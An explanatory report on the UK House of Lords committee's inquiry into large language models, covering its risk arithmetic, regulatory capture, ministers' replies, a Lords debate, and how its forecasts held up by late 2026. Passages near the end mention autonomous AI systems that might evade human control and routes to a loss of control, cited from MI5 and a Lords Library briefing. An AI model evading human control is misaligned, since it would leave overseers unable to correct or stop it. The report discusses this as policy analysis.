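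The result also depends on the assumed size of the disaster. If the disaster cost £50 billion, every expected loss would be five times larger, so at a 1% chance the institute would have to remove only a fifth of the risk. The calculation leaves out deaths and the institute's other work, such as studying ordinary crime. It also doesn't help a minister decide how much to spend on extinction risk, because the expected loss is enormous for any chance above zero.

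The same arithmetic can justify paying for research even when a full precaution looks too expensive. Suppose ministers think the chance of the £10 billion disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, and that a £300 million precaution would halve it. On average, the precaution prevents an expected loss of about £252 million, so they decide against it. If scientists could tell them which figure was right, they would buy the precaution only if it was 10%, in which case it would prevent £500 million of expected loss and leave them £200 million better off. There is an even chance of that, so knowing the right figure is worth £100 million.

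Real research never gives such a certain answer, so it would be worth less. But the example supports what the committee called an immediate priority. McLean had told it that an AI catastrophe, unlike a pandemic, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish the engineering routes by which a catastrophe could happen and the signs that one was approaching. People can want that list whether they think the danger is tiny or large, because it would help show who is right.

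### Capture and conflicts of interest

The committee thought the risk of regulatory capture was "real and growing". It worried about lobbying, officials' dependence on the companies' expertise, and groupthink. If everyone officials consult thinks alike, policy may favour the companies without anyone intending it.

Some of the warnings came from parties with a stake in the outcome. Marc Andreessen's investment firm repeated his warning about a protected cartel and said it could be based on "speculative claims of AI risk". The committee recognised that organisations could have reasons to downplay risks as well as exaggerate them. It wanted the department to measure how each new policy affected competition, appoint people to argue against its proposals, and publish draft standards for comment.

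The committee treated Hogarth's appointment as an example of a wider problem. He and his investment platform had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the government's taskforce. The department said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe. The committee said there was no suggestion that his investments were linked to the government's change of policy, and it praised him for accepting a financial loss. But it complained that the public could not see which safeguards applied or whether he had completed them. It recommended that anyone in such a post confirm this publicly within six months.

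The committee did not fully resolve the tension between expertise and independence. It wanted more secondments from industry because the government lacked expertise, but people on secondment may have loyalties to a former or future employer. Publishing people's interests helps with shareholdings but does much less about shared assumptions, so the committee also asked for ethicists and social scientists among the institute's advisers.

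### The government's reply

In her reply of 17 April 2024, Donelan accepted that "some binding measures will ultimately be required" for developers of highly capable models. But she would not "rush to regulate" while the risks and remedies were poorly understood. The reply contains no commitment to compulsory tests or to a power of recall.

Donelan offered more on the smaller points. The government was preparing a register of AI risks that would cover both catastrophes and bias. It would spend £10 million on preparing regulators, or about £110,000 each if split equally among Britain's roughly 90 regulators. Early work on liability supported BT's complaint, since businesses that used AI could be responsible for risks they could neither understand nor reduce. Donelan pointed to the department's existing policy on conflicts of interest. She turned down for now a suggestion that the government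 commission its own language model for public services, saying the market was changing too quickly.

The committee answered on 2 May. Stowell (2024) was pleased that ministers agreed with its assessment of what was at stake and saw "far-sighted thinking" in several areas. Her sharpest criticism was about copyright, one of the present harms in the dispute. The committee had found it unfair that technology companies trained models on creative work without permission or payment. Ministers had hoped the two sides would agree on a voluntary code, but the talks failed. The House of Lords press notice *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report* quotes Stowell's view that the government's reluctance to act amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices".

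In a second letter two weeks later, Donelan (2024) rejected the idea that ministers depended on outside experts. She wrote that the government had hired its own researchers and engineers with experience from leading AI companies, and that this had not compromised its impartiality. Such hiring addresses the worry about a lack of expertise better than the worry about groupthink. She added that the AI Safety Institute "is not a regulator", so the one body able to examine the most advanced models still had no power over them.

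### The Lords debate the report

By the time the House of Lords debated the report, on 21 November 2024, Labour was in government. According to the official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell told the House that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities. She still wanted compulsory tests for the riskiest models, but warned that ministers would defeat the purpose if they set the bar too low and caught too many businesses. She also objected to Labour's cancellation of a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh, which she thought sent the wrong message about Britain's ambition.

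Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, thought it had taken the worst risk too lightly. He counted seven paragraphs on existential risk out of 259. The committee had written that it hoped concern about the subject would decline, but he was "not happy to rely on hope". He compared precautions to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison supports taking some precautions, but the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be estimated from past records as the risk of a house fire can. Lord Griffiths, a Labour member of the committee, said he had dissented from its optimism during the inquiry. He recalled his conversations with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project once it was clear that Germany was not building a bomb. He wanted to hear more from scientists who, like Geoffrey Hinton, would speak out from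 inside their field.

Lord Vallance, the science minister, promised binding requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. But when members asked about compulsory testing, he said the voluntary system was "the correct one" because it had made companies want to come to the institute. He did not explain how binding requirements would fit with a voluntary system. On existential risk, he quoted Yann LeCun, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", then cited Hinton as holding the opposite view and Demis Hassabis as somewhere in between. He said only that officials would have to consider whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge.

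### The forecasts by late 2026

The committee's three-year forecast period ends in February 2027. By early December 2026, no known AI incident had killed more than 1,000 people in Britain or cost tens of billions of pounds, so the forecast about catastrophe had held for almost the whole period. The July 2024 general election also passed without the lasting dispute over the result that the committee had described as a reasonable worst case.

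The committee was probably right, but three years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence for its view over a much more worried one. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of a catastrophe in that period at 1% and another at 20%. Both expected no catastrophe, the first with 99% confidence and the second with 80%. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the first by only about 55 to 45.

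Its account of what the technology could do has become outdated faster. In 2023 Chris Anley, a cyber security expert, told members that language models made hacking more efficient and easier to take up, without any dramatic leap in ability. By late 2026 OpenAI's tools could beat the renamed AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test. AI had also become much better at long-term planning, which Russell had named as a missing ability, as Claude's 11-day translation of a large software project showed. The committee had allowed for such surprises, writing of a "realistic possibility" of sudden leaps.

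The forecast about existential risk runs to 2034, so it is too early to judge. The committee hoped that concern would decline, but it has not. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said the service had to consider autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. He said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" but thought it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The Lords, whose committee had given the subject seven paragraphs two years earlier, scheduled a debate on his warning for 8 January 2026.

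The House of Lords Library, which prepares impartial briefings for members, described the same two routes to a loss of control as officials had before the Bletchley summit. It reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet actively undermine human control, but that some of the necessary abilities were improving and nobody knew how quickly they would develop. More than 100 parliamentarians supported ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence. Parliament was clearly paying more attention to the question, though the briefing does not show that Parliament as a whole had changed its mind.

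Progress on warning signs was slow. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for a loss of control, and RAND reported in July 2025, nearly a year and a half after the committee had called warning signs an immediate priority. According to the House of Lords Library, one of RAND's main recommendations was that governments and developers should agree on what a loss of control is and how to detect one.

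The committee's judgement of voluntary promises is harder to assess. Companies have continued to let the institute test their models, which a sceptic might not have expected. But the committee was concerned about what would happen when a company refused, and the government still has no answer. The Lords asked for a power to halt releases in February 2024, when the models were much weaker, and a House of Commons committee still listed its absence among the gaps in November 2026.
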